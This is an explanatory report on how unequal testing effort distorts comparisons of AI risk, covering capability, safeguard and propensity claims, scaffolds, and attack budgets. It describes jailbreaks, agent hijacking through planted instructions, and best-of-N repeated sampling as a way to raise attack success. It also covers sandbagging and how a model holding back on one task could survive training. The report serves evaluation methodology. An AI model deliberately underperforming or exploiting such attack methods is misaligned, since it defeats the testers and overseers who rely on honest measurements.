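# Unequal elicitation effort in comparisons of AI risk

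## How testing effort enters a comparison of AI risk

Elicitation means getting a trained AI model to show what it can do or will do, using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Testers use it to find out whether a model is dangerous, for example whether it could help someone break into a computer network or misuse biology. Elicitation effort is the resources they use for this work (expert hours, attempts, tokens, money, tuning, access to the model). Elicitation is asymmetric when the systems being compared received different effort, or effort that suited one better than another. The difference in their scores then combines differences between the systems with differences in how they were tested.

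Elicitation matters because nobody can determine a model's abilities from its design. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, observe that developers learn what a system can do only by testing it, and that even testing sometimes fails to reveal this. A model may fail a task when the tester types a bare question, then complete it when given better instructions, a web browser and ten attempts. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual techniques. Testers can write prompts that push the model to plan, give it a command line or internet access, or generate several answers and keep the best one. They can also place the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can work as an agent on tasks with many steps.

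### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model completes a task in a test, it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have chosen a poor prompt, withheld a tool the task needed, or stopped the run too early. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which the non-profit evaluator METR estimated the length of tasks that models can finish, describes its results as a "reasonable lower bound".

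The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model would have shown under the best elicitation available. Testers can seldom measure it, because today's best methods may be surpassed within a year. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. For that study, researchers trained language models to hide a capability until someone supplied a password, so they knew in advance what a good method should find. Testers of ordinary models lack that knowledge. METR (2024) warned in its elicitation guidelines that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, states that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

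A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the test has enough tasks and sound grading. Lucky guesses on a short test can raise the score above the model's real ability, and so can a grader that marks wrong answers as right.

### Attacks on safeguards

Most providers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters or monitors. Red teaming is trying to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A jailbreak is an input that gets the system to give help its safeguards are meant to block.

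Red teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals they achieved against a system under a stated rule for counting success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because the rate usually counts goals, not attacks. Under a common rule, a tester who words one harmful request in fifty ways and gets a single harmful answer has achieved that goal, so extra tries can raise the rate but never lower it. A system that gives a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts will look almost secure after one try per goal and almost defenceless after several hundred.

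Open-weight models are a special case because anyone can download, run and modify their parameters. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals a developer trained into such a model, and users can switch off any monitor that came with it.

### Three kinds of claim

Comparisons of AI risk make different sorts of claim, and effort enters each of them differently.

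A capability claim is about what a model can do when well elicited. In METR's study, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a 38% success rate on HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks, and GPT-4o averaged 30%. "Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better at this work than GPT-4o" is a comparative capability claim.

A safeguard claim is about how hard it is to get harmful help from a system despite its protections. The UK AI Security Institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes in the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public, and over seven hours in the later system, where it required a new attack.

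A propensity claim is about how often a model misbehaves without being asked to. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that its o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming on one set of tests, while o4-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4 with step-by-step reasoning switched on did worse. Opus 4 did better with reasoning off, so a seemingly technical setting changed how it compared with the other models.

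A result from one kind of test is weak evidence about the others. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation. The tests also treat refusals differently. Capability testers don't want safeguards to interfere, because a refusal lowers the score without showing any lack of ability, whereas safeguard testers are studying the refusals themselves.

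### The arithmetic of an unequal test

Let C be the score a system would get if fully elicited, and let g be the amount by which the actual test fell short of it. The observed score is C − g. For two systems A and B, and leaving chance variation aside, the observed difference is

(C_A − g_A) − (C_B − g_B) = (C_A − C_B) − (g_A − g_B).

The term in the first bracket on the right is the real difference between the models, which is what readers want to know. The other term is the difference in shortfalls, which results from how the models were tested. Suppose two models would both score 60 under full elicitation. One team spends months on model A and gets a score 5 points below that. Another team spends an afternoon on model B with a standard prompt and gets a score 25 points below.

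| | Model A | Model B | A − B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full score, C | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Shortfall, g | 5 | 25 | −20 |
| Observed score, C − g | 55 | 35 | 20 |

Suppose less effort goes into testing model B than model A, so that A scores 5 points below its full capability and B scores 25 below. If both models' full scores were 60, A would score 55 and B 35, and two equal models would appear 20 points apart. The same shortfalls can also reverse a ranking. If B's full score were 70, it would be the more capable model by 10 points but would score 45, 10 points below A.

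Two weak tests can still give a sound comparison if they underestimate both models by the same amount. If two models could each score 60 but both teams' tests fell 25 points short, both models would score 35 and the comparison would correctly show no difference. Each score would still badly understate the danger, which matters when judging whether a model crosses a fixed threshold.

Unequal effort makes the more thoroughly tested system look riskier. Testers come closer to finding its full capabilities, so it looks more capable relative to the other system than it would if both had received equal effort. When the comparison uses attack success rates, the same error makes it look less secure.

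In METR's comparison, staff spent two to three engineer-weeks eliciting each of two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran all the others on the same scaffold with minor changes at most. Some of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's eight-point lead over GPT-4o may therefore come from the extra elicitation work, but we can't tell how much from the published scores. The later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 46% without that work, against 38% for the original. Any advantage in effort probably went to the original, so the finding that the later version was better is, if anything, more reliable than it appears from the scores alone.

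The formula is limited in two ways. First, what counts as full elicitation depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse, testers might justify their effort by having more access than the public would get, such as a version of the model without safety training. For a model that might cause harm on its own, testers would have to come close to the true limit of its abilities, and nobody yet knows how to show that they have. Second, in propensity claims, C is a rate of misbehaviour under stated conditions rather than a maximum. Testers who press a model hard enough can produce more misbehaviour than those conditions would. The shortfall is then negative, and the score is not a lower bound on C.

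### Why the bias stays out of sight

Authors often report scores without the testing effort behind them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Many recent models can run with step-by-step reasoning on or off. Among papers on such models, only 2.2% of the abstracts and 21.2% of the full texts they checked disclosed which setting the researchers had used, a basic detail of the test. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Even careful authors may disclose effort where few readers will see it, as METR did by reporting its engineer-weeks in an appendix on limitations.

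Scaffolds can also distort comparisons between models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, held the tasks fixed and found that the choice of scaffold alone could change one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. If one team tests model A on its best scaffold and another tests model B on a different one, the published scores look like measurements of the models alone, but each also depends on the scaffold.

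Confidence intervals do not account for unequal testing effort. An interval describes how much a score might vary if the testers drew another sample of tasks and ran the same test again, so it does not reflect a flaw that would recur every time. In the worked example, with 1,000 independent tasks per model, the usual 95% interval for the difference would run from about 16 to 24 points, although the true difference is zero. Ten thousand tasks would only narrow the interval around the same wrong estimate, to between about 19 and 21 points.

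A clear example comes from medicine. In *Preoperative prevalence and risk factors for thromboembolic events following tibial plateau fractures*, Herold, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) studied patients at one German hospital who were awaiting surgery for a break at the top of the shinbone. Until August 2020, doctors scanned for blood clots only when they suspected one, and they found clots in 3.7% of cases (95% interval 1.9 to 6.8). The hospital then introduced routine scanning, and doctors found clots in 20.0% of the cases scanned (15.1 to 26.0). The intervals do not overlap, but the researchers attribute the rise to the scanning, not to a real increase in clots. Of the 41 cases found under the new routine, 28 had shown no clinical signs. Anyone comparing the two periods without knowing that the scanning had changed would have concluded that clots had become five times as common.

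The hospital's early figures also show that people test more where they already suspect a problem. Some AI developers build this pattern into their rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety plans, quotes one framework under which the developer runs in-depth tests, with elicitation, if preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it can give two equally able models different scores. A model that narrowly passes the first screen keeps its low score, while one that narrowly fails goes on to the in-depth tests and gets a higher score. The review separately criticizes the framework for not showing that its elicitation would match the efforts of real attackers.

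A developer's familiarity with its own models has a similar effect. OpenAI said it was difficult to compare its models fairly with Anthropic's because it had different access to them and knew its own models deeply. In one test, OpenAI took conversations that human red teamers had developed against particular OpenAI models and replayed them word for word to the Claude models. The Claude models did very well, slightly better than o3. OpenAI said this was expected because the attacks had been aimed at its own models, and added that other models might have weaknesses the test did not cover.

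Access also affects how thoroughly a model can be tested. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, argues in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that researchers can modify and study open-weight models more freely than closed ones. This makes open-weight models valuable for science, but it also exposes them to kinds of testing that closed models may not undergo. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it often lacks the access it would need to train a model further, and that for this and other reasons it may underestimate the most a model can do. The error bars on its charts cover variation between tasks but don't account for this possible underestimate.

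### Who relies on the comparisons

Developers use test results to decide what to release. In the usual procedure, as Barnett and Thiergart describe it, the developer works out how a model could cause harm, designs tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer responds, for example by holding it back. If the model fails, the developer treats it as probably safe, even if it failed only because the elicitation was weak. Comparing the model with an older one can make this problem worse. If staff know the old model well but have had the new one for only a week, the new one may seem no more dangerous than the old one even when it is.

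Governments commission such tests and quote them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That comparison measured effort itself, so the hours are at least visible. A reader would still want to know whether the experts had the same skill and prior knowledge when they tested each system.

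Companies that buy AI systems often learn of the results through the trade press. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* presented the 2025 exchange to business readers as a guide to what their own evaluations should include. The article repeated the warning that the tests were not a like-for-like comparison. It also reported that Anthropic had left out one OpenAI model, o3-pro, because the model did not work with the interface that Anthropic's testing tools best supported. A firm considering o3-pro would have found no result for it, for a reason unrelated to its safety.

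## Defining the claim and deciding what to hold equal

Two evaluators can each treat a pair of systems equally and still rank them differently. One might send both systems the same prompts, while the other spends the same number of expert hours on each. Both rankings can be correct because the evaluators measured different things. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the comparison should establish before dividing up effort.

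### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues set out a way to do this for attack success rates, and argue that it carries over to other tests of generative AI. In their example, one jailbreak method achieves 65% of its goals and a rival achieves 40%. Those figures only describe what happened in the test. Anyone who concludes that the first method is superior is also inferring something about attacks nobody ran, and judging that the success rate is a good indicator of superiority.

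An attack success rate is evidence about an estimand, the exact quantity in the world that the testers want to estimate. Testers define the estimand by specifying which responses count as harmful (the success criterion), which harmful requests matter and how often each comes up (the distribution of goals), and the attacker's knowledge, resources and constraints (the conditions of attack). Together these make up a threat model, a computer security term for a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have.

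Let α(s, D, c) be the probability that an attacker working under conditions c achieves a goal drawn from the distribution D, as judged by criterion s. Testers can only estimate α from the success rate on a finite list of prompts, scored by a person or program that applies s imperfectly.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of such rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, means that the two estimands are worth comparing. They illustrate it with a clinical trial that compares three-year survival under standard care with two-year survival under a new treatment. Some patients who live two years will die in the third, so the new treatment would look better even if it were no more effective, and enrolling more patients would not fix this. They found the same problem in research on jailbreaks, where one method scored 89% and another 31%. Testers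 had generated 392 responses to each request for the first method and judged the most promising one, but had generated only one response to each request for the second.

The second condition, measurement validity, means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. A poor list of prompts can violate this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a large jailbreak study. A full answer would clearly have violated the provider's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A system that readily discussed election campaigns would look unsafe on that list, regardless of how it handled dangerous requests. Validity can also fail if judges make more mistakes on one system's answers than on another's.

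Unequal effort can violate either condition. Suppose testers attack system A for a week (conditions c₁) and system B for an afternoon (c₂). A published claim that compares α_A(c₁) with α_B(c₂) is incoherent in the same way as the survival comparison. A claim that both figures show what a week of attack would achieve is coherent, but the figure for B is not a valid measurement of what a week would achieve against B.

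A comparison can use the same input text for each system, the same resources, the same attacker, or the same point at which the attacker gives up. Each of these is a different standard of equality.

### The same inputs

Under this standard, both systems get the same prompts, scaffold and settings. The result supports a claim about how the systems behave in that set-up, which is sometimes what the reader needs. For example, a bank choosing a model for an assistant it has already built wants to know how each candidate behaves in the bank's own software.

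In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested four open-weight models in a simulated bank and counted how often they followed the rules on matters such as refunds and loan withdrawals ("harness" is another word for scaffold). One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, ranked first (93.6% of cases correct) when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, and last (82.1%) when it had to find the bank's policy through a search tool. Neighbouring models' error margins overlapped, and the evidence that scaffolds affected the models differently fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so readers should not rely much on the exact order. Still, a bank whose assistant relies on search should use the results from the search scaffold.

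A ranking from one set-up misleads readers who take it as a fact about the models alone. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 63 command-line tasks in several scaffolds. Claude solved 36 tasks and GPT 31 in the OpenHands scaffold, but Claude solved 19 and GPT 38 in the PI scaffold. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be chance, but its 19-task deficit in PI is too large to dismiss, and an evaluator who had run only OpenHands would have missed it.

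The disadvantage may be larger for weaker models, though the evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. On one measure of success, models with lower average scores had scores that varied more between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.73). On another measure, average score and variation had little relation (+0.16).

Using the same inputs takes little expert time, since the evaluator prepares one test and runs it twice, and other people can repeat the test. But using the same inputs does not equalize spending. In PI, Claude cost $20.28 per task and GPT cost $4.66.

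### The same resources

An evaluator can instead give each system the same number of expert hours, the same token budget or the same amount of money, and adapt the prompts and tools to each. This supports claims about what an evaluator can elicit with a given budget, such as "40 hours of expert work gets more harmful help from A than from B". It also prevents an evaluator from favouring one system by tuning prompts for it alone. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their default prompts was enough to change the rankings.

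The evaluator has to decide which resource to hold equal, because models that use the same amount of one resource can use very different amounts of another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the same 559 chess puzzles. Muse Spark 1.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna both solved about 32% of them. Muse Spark wrote about 8,200 tokens per position and Luna about 1,500, yet Muse Spark was slightly cheaper, at $1.68 per thousand positions against $1.92. A tight token limit would have cut off Muse Spark long before Luna, whereas an equal dollar limit would have affected both about equally.

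The choice of scaffold also affects how many tokens a system needs. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that it could change the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. If two systems run in different scaffolds, an equal token budget may let one finish its work and stop the other near the start. Using settings with the same name doesn't guarantee equal effort either. Li and colleagues requested "high" reasoning effort everywhere, but caution that this label need not mean the same amount of thinking in each scaffold.

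Equal hours favour the system that the testers already know, because they can begin attacking it at once but must spend part of their time on an unfamiliar system learning how it behaves. Past work also matters, since an evaluator who starts counting hours today leaves out all the earlier work on the familiar system. The main difficulty in counting it is record-keeping, which is manageable for new work but hard for work that nobody logged at the time.

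### The same attacker

The evaluator can also specify an attacker and do to each system whatever that attacker would do. The prompts may then differ completely between systems, and the hours spent on each may differ too. This approach suits claims about safeguards, which are usually about what a real person could get out of a system.

Elicitation then represents what an attacker could do. The UK AI Security Institute uses its elicitation experiments partly to relate a model's capabilities to the skills and resources of different malicious actors. Actors vary in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, whether they know enough about the subject to write good prompts and check the answers, and how much computing power they can afford. A novice who cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one may get nothing useful from a system that an expert could exploit in an hour. Testers who want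 to represent the novice have to avoid using some of their own knowledge.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats testers as stand-ins for the people who might misuse the system. If the testers are at least as capable as those people, their result is an upper bound on what those people would achieve. It is still only a lower bound on the model's own ability, since a more capable team might get a better result from the model.

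Redwood Research judges whether the bound holds by comparing labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists, and each member would probably be more skilled. The bound can fail as outsiders find better methods, because no team can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community. A developer whose model stays on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve and respond if the results get worse, but no developer can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

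Upper bounds alone don't give a ranking. Suppose an amateur would achieve 10% of harmful goals against system A and 30% against system B, and a professional red team achieves 90% against both. The team has found a valid upper bound on the amateur's success against each system, but has missed that B is easier for an amateur to attack. To compare the systems, the testers need to match the ability of the attacker they have named.

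This standard can still favour one system if the testers bring private knowledge of the other. If a working jailbreak for a popular system is already public, however, a real attacker would use it, so its worse result is fair. The standard takes a lot of skilled labour because people have to work on each system separately. The attacker's profile is also based on guesses that are hard to check.

### The same exhaustion

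The evaluator can keep working on each system until further effort adds little to its score. This approach suits capability claims because it is meant to bring each system close to its fully elicited score.

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) show how accuracy can plateau as prompts improve. They ran six models on seven benchmarks with five kinds of prompt. Average accuracy was 60.5% with the benchmark's standard prompt and 61.4% with a restructured version. It rose to 66.2% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Using software to search for still better prompts raised it only to 66.3%.

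The models started at different distances from that plateau. o3 Mini, which already reasons before answering, scored 2.3 points higher with its best prompt than with the standard one, while the small open-weight Qwen3 4B scored 12.6 points higher. When each model used its best prompt, the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks, and the gap between the top two models shrank from about 6 points to 3. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) also found large changes in ranking and recommends optimizing prompts before evaluating any model for practical use, though it tried only two methods and did not repeat the runs.

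A plateau may only mean that one method has stopped helping. Lesort and colleagues tried six automatic ways of improving prompts on their chess puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3% with a plain prompt and 27.0% after one method, so an evaluator with no other method might have stopped there. Another method raised its score to 33.9%. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 16.3% with the best of the six methods, but 17.6% with a prompt that the researchers had developed on a weaker model. To apply the standard evenly, an evaluator should try the same range of methods on both systems and use the same stopping rule.

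Deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) could also produce a flat curve. Redwood Research distinguishes tests in which evaluators stand in for human attackers from tests of what a model might do by itself once something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour. One way to address sandbagging is to train the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others, since training should remove a habit of holding back if the habit appears in the training tasks. The essay shows how this could fail with ten tasks split evenly between training and testing. If the model holds back only on the task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, training won't remove the habit.

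Eliciting each system to exhaustion takes a lot of resources, and nobody knows how much in advance. It can also favour the familiar system, because the methods on the evaluator's list probably came from earlier work on it. Elicitation can also go too far. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns that evaluators who tune prompts on the same tasks they report can misestimate a model's ability. Evaluators should keep a separate set of tasks for the final score.

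### Dividing 100 expert hours

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an evaluator has 100 expert hours to compare a familiar system with one that came out last week. She spent 60 hours on the familiar system last year, including 20 learning how it behaves. The new system will also take her 20 hours to learn.

If she holds inputs equal, she reuses last year's prompts and scaffold. Getting them to run takes 5 hours for the familiar system and 15 for the new one, and she spends the remaining 80 hours writing and checking test tasks for both. Both systems get identical inputs, but the prompts reflect 60 hours of work on the familiar system alone.

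If an evaluator holds resources equal, she might spend 50 hours on each system. The new system then gets 30 productive hours, because the first 20 go to learning how to work with it. The familiar system gets 50, which brings its total to 90 with the 40 productive hours from last year. If she counts all 60 hours of last year's work toward the total, she would instead spend 20 hours on the familiar system and 80 on the new one. Each system would then have 80 hours in total, 60 of them productive.

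She holds the attacker equal by specifying a skilled amateur with 40 hours and access to anything public. She spends 20 hours collecting what is publicly known about both systems and allows 40 hours of attack on each. A colleague who has never worked on the familiar system should attack it, because her own notes would give the imagined amateur a head start. If a public attack works on the first day, she records one day as the result and leaves the remaining hours unused.

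For equal exhaustion, she works in ten-hour blocks and stops when two blocks in a row each add less than 2 points to a system's score. The familiar system gains 3, 1 and 1 points in its first three blocks, so she stops after 30 hours. The new system gets the remaining 70 hours and is still gaining 3 points in the last block when the budget runs out. She can report that the familiar system reached a plateau but the new one did not, so the new system's ranking could still rise.

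| Standard | Hours on familiar system | Hours on new system | Hours on shared work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same inputs | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| Same resources, counting new hours only | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Same resources, counting past hours | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Same attacker | up to 40 | up to 40 | 20 |
| Same exhaustion | 30 | 70 | 0 |

She could truthfully write "we applied equal effort to both systems" above any of these rows, even though the hours spent on the new system range from 15 to 80.

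### Whether identical treatment is already fair

Many evaluators would object that this is needlessly complicated, because if both systems face exactly the same test, any difference beyond chance must come from the systems. Vats and Golev take this view, writing that comparisons between models are valid when the scaffold is fixed. Identical treatment also limits the evaluator's discretion. Someone who tailors prompts to each system can try harder on one without others noticing, and perhaps without realizing it themselves.

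Some evidence indicates that scaffolds matter less than the most dramatic examples suggest. Vats and Golev found that changing the scaffold moved a given model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Huyut cites Gringras (2026), a study of six models in which the scaffold accounted for 0.5% of the variation in measured safety.

Identical prompts and scaffolds can still make a comparison unequal, because someone may have developed them on one system, keeping what helped that system and dropping what did not. When OpenAI tested Claude by replaying attacks that red teamers had developed against OpenAI's own models, the inputs were identical but the test was not equally hard.

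Lesort and colleagues tested how well prompts carry over between models by giving the best prompt for each of seven models, unchanged, to seven other models. In the 49 pairings, the borrowed prompt raised the average score 31 times, lowered it 16 times and made no difference twice. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had helped its own model more than any other prompt had, but it lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt from Jev 1.13 improved all seven. Evaluators therefore can't rule out that a prompt developed on one system will handicap another, although it won't always do so.

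A scaffold can also suit one model better than another by accident. Li and colleagues traced some of the differences they found to ordinary software rules that were the same for every model. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them by Kimi K3, which kept leaving out a required part of an editing command. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block a run indefinitely. GPT usually set its own limits and did well with PI.

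A scaffold can have a small average effect and still change the gap between two models substantially. If it raises one model's score by ten points and lowers another's by ten, its average effect is zero, but the gap between them changes by 20 points. Huyut's five scaffolds differed by 4.8 points when averaged over the four models, but by 11.5 points for qwen3.8-flash-next alone. Huyut reports that Gringras also found large differences in how individual models responded.

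Chouldechova and colleagues argue more generally that repeating the same procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. A comparison that uses the same test for two systems can be invalid if, for example, the developer trained the newer one on the test questions. Some comparisons also need different procedures, such as a study of toxic speech in Canada, which needs one definition of toxicity but separate tests in English and French.

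The International Network similarly advises evaluators always to score outputs in the same way, but to decide how far to standardize prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test. A prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. This is not yet settled practice, because the guidance builds on a US document that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described in January 2026 as a preliminary draft for comment. The guidance also does not cover red teaming or propensity tests, where evaluators face the same choice.

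Running each model in its own developer's scaffold is a possible compromise that can make a large difference to scores, but it does not bring every model equally close to its best. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of software tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of three benchmarks, while OpenAI's Codex was never the best for GPT.

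A better compromise is to choose the shared scaffold that suits the models most evenly. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares each model's result in a scaffold with that model's best result in any scaffold. OpenCode came closest to the best results overall, and it fell short by a similar margin for all three models in the comparison. Evaluators who cannot run that many combinations could try two scaffolds with different origins. If the ranking stays the same, the objection has much more force. If it reverses, the evaluator should limit the claim to the set-up they tested.

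### Choosing a standard

Capability and safeguard claims need different standards because extra effort affects their measurements differently. More effort brings a capability score closer to what the model can do. In a safeguard test, unlimited effort can hide the difference between a system that fails in ten minutes and one that fails after seven hours, so the evaluator has to hold the attacker constant and can treat the time to failure as a result.

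For claims about propensity, giving both systems the same inputs is usually the right way to start, because extra pressure can raise the rate being measured. This holds only if both systems understand the scenario equally well.

| Claim | What to hold equal | Main bias to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability: what each model can do when well elicited | Exhaustion, using the same range of methods | One system may still be improving when the budget runs out |
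| Capability in one particular product or workflow | Inputs | The ranking may change in another scaffold |
| Capability for a given budget | Resources, including past work | Equal tokens, hours and money may give different rankings |
| Safeguards: what a stated attacker could obtain | Attacker | Testers may have private knowledge of one system |
| Safeguards: how much work a successful attack takes | Attacker, with time or cost as the result | Testers may start with an unpublished attack on one system |
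| Propensity: how often each model misbehaves unprompted | Inputs | The scenarios may suit one system better than the other |

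## Setting attack budgets in safeguard comparisons

Testers comparing how well two systems resist misuse have to set an attack budget, which is the number of attempts, hours or dollars they allow for attacking each system. Even if both systems get the same budget, its size can affect the ranking, so a ranking at ten attempts may not hold at a hundred.

### How success grows with repeated tries

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a system may refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. Let p be the probability that a single try at a harmful goal succeeds. The try fails with probability 1 − p. If tries are independent and p stays the same, k tries in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

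1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% after one attempt, about 10% after ten and about 63% after a hundred. More attempts raise this chance even though the system gets no weaker.

An attack success rate averages this chance over many goals, and p varies between them. For n goals with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected rate after k tries per goal is

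R(k) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k].

When k is 1, this is the average of the probabilities. At larger budgets, it also depends on how the probabilities vary across goals. Suppose one system has a 10% chance of yielding on each try at any goal, while another always yields on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest. Both score 10% with a single try per goal. With 50 tries per goal, the first would score over 99% and the second would still score 10%.

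Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread in an experiment with 100 harmful requests and two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They varied how random the models' answers were. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate for 49 tries rose as the answers became more random. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which can grow into a large chance over many tries.

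Government testers have found a similar pattern in agent hijacking, where an attacker plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports January 2025 tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. On five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on the first attempt and 80% of the time when the testers allowed 25 attempts. If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, and the success rate would have been practically 100%. Some of the attacks must therefore have had very little chance of working, even with many attempts.

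### How the budget can reverse a ranking

Suppose system A yields with probability 1% on every goal, while system B yields with probability 5% on half of the goals and never on the other half.

| Tries per goal | Success against A | Success against B | Which looks worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.5% | B |
| 10 | 9.6% | 20.1% | B |
| 65 | 48.0% | 48.2% | About equal |
| 100 | 63.4% | 49.7% | A |
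| 300 | 95.1% | 50.0% | A |

B looks twice as bad as A at ten tries. The curves cross between 65 and 66 tries, and after that A looks worse, because B's score never rises above 50%. Both rankings are correct, but for different attackers. Someone who types a few requests by hand will have more success against B, while someone who runs a program overnight will have more success against A.

Now suppose the testers give A 100 tries and B only 10. They would report 63% for A and 20% for B, so A would look three times as bad, even though B was the worse system at 10 tries each. Giving A 10 tries and B 100 would be just as misleading. The scores would be about 10% and 50%, so B would look worse, although A is the worse system at 100 tries each.

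In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a reversal like this between two attack methods run against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The method that did worse on a single try had overtaken the other by 15 tries.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, first compared a method that used one response per goal, which scored 32%, with a method that used up to 25, which scored 64%. When both were limited to five responses, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. The change also removed most of the second method's parallel searches, so the response limit may not explain the whole swing. They report that their experiments did not reverse the order of the three models they attacked. A change in attack budget could still arithmetically reverse the order of systems, so testers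 should check for a reversal but not assume one in a particular case.

### What repetition achieves without any skill

Chouldechova and colleagues criticised a comparison in which one jailbreak method had 392 responses per request and the other had one. The first scored 89% and the second 31%. The 392 responses came from running Llama 2 13B Chat under 49 settings, with eight responses at each.

If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. A method given 392 tries could therefore have scored far higher than its rival without being better on any single try. The rival had produced 500 versions of each request along the way, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have taken the best result from 392 of them.

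Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much repetition could achieve with no attack. An earlier study had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries each and compared them with a baseline, the unaltered request sent once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, that baseline had a success rate of 31%. When they sent the same unaltered requests 50 times each, with the randomness of the answers set high, the success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others below 60%.

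The 83% and 88% came from different judges, so the five-point gap between them means little. Some of the requests were harmless, which makes all these figures look more alarming than they should. Even so, much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts. A tester can measure the effect of repetition by sending the unaltered requests as many times as the attack is allowed to try.

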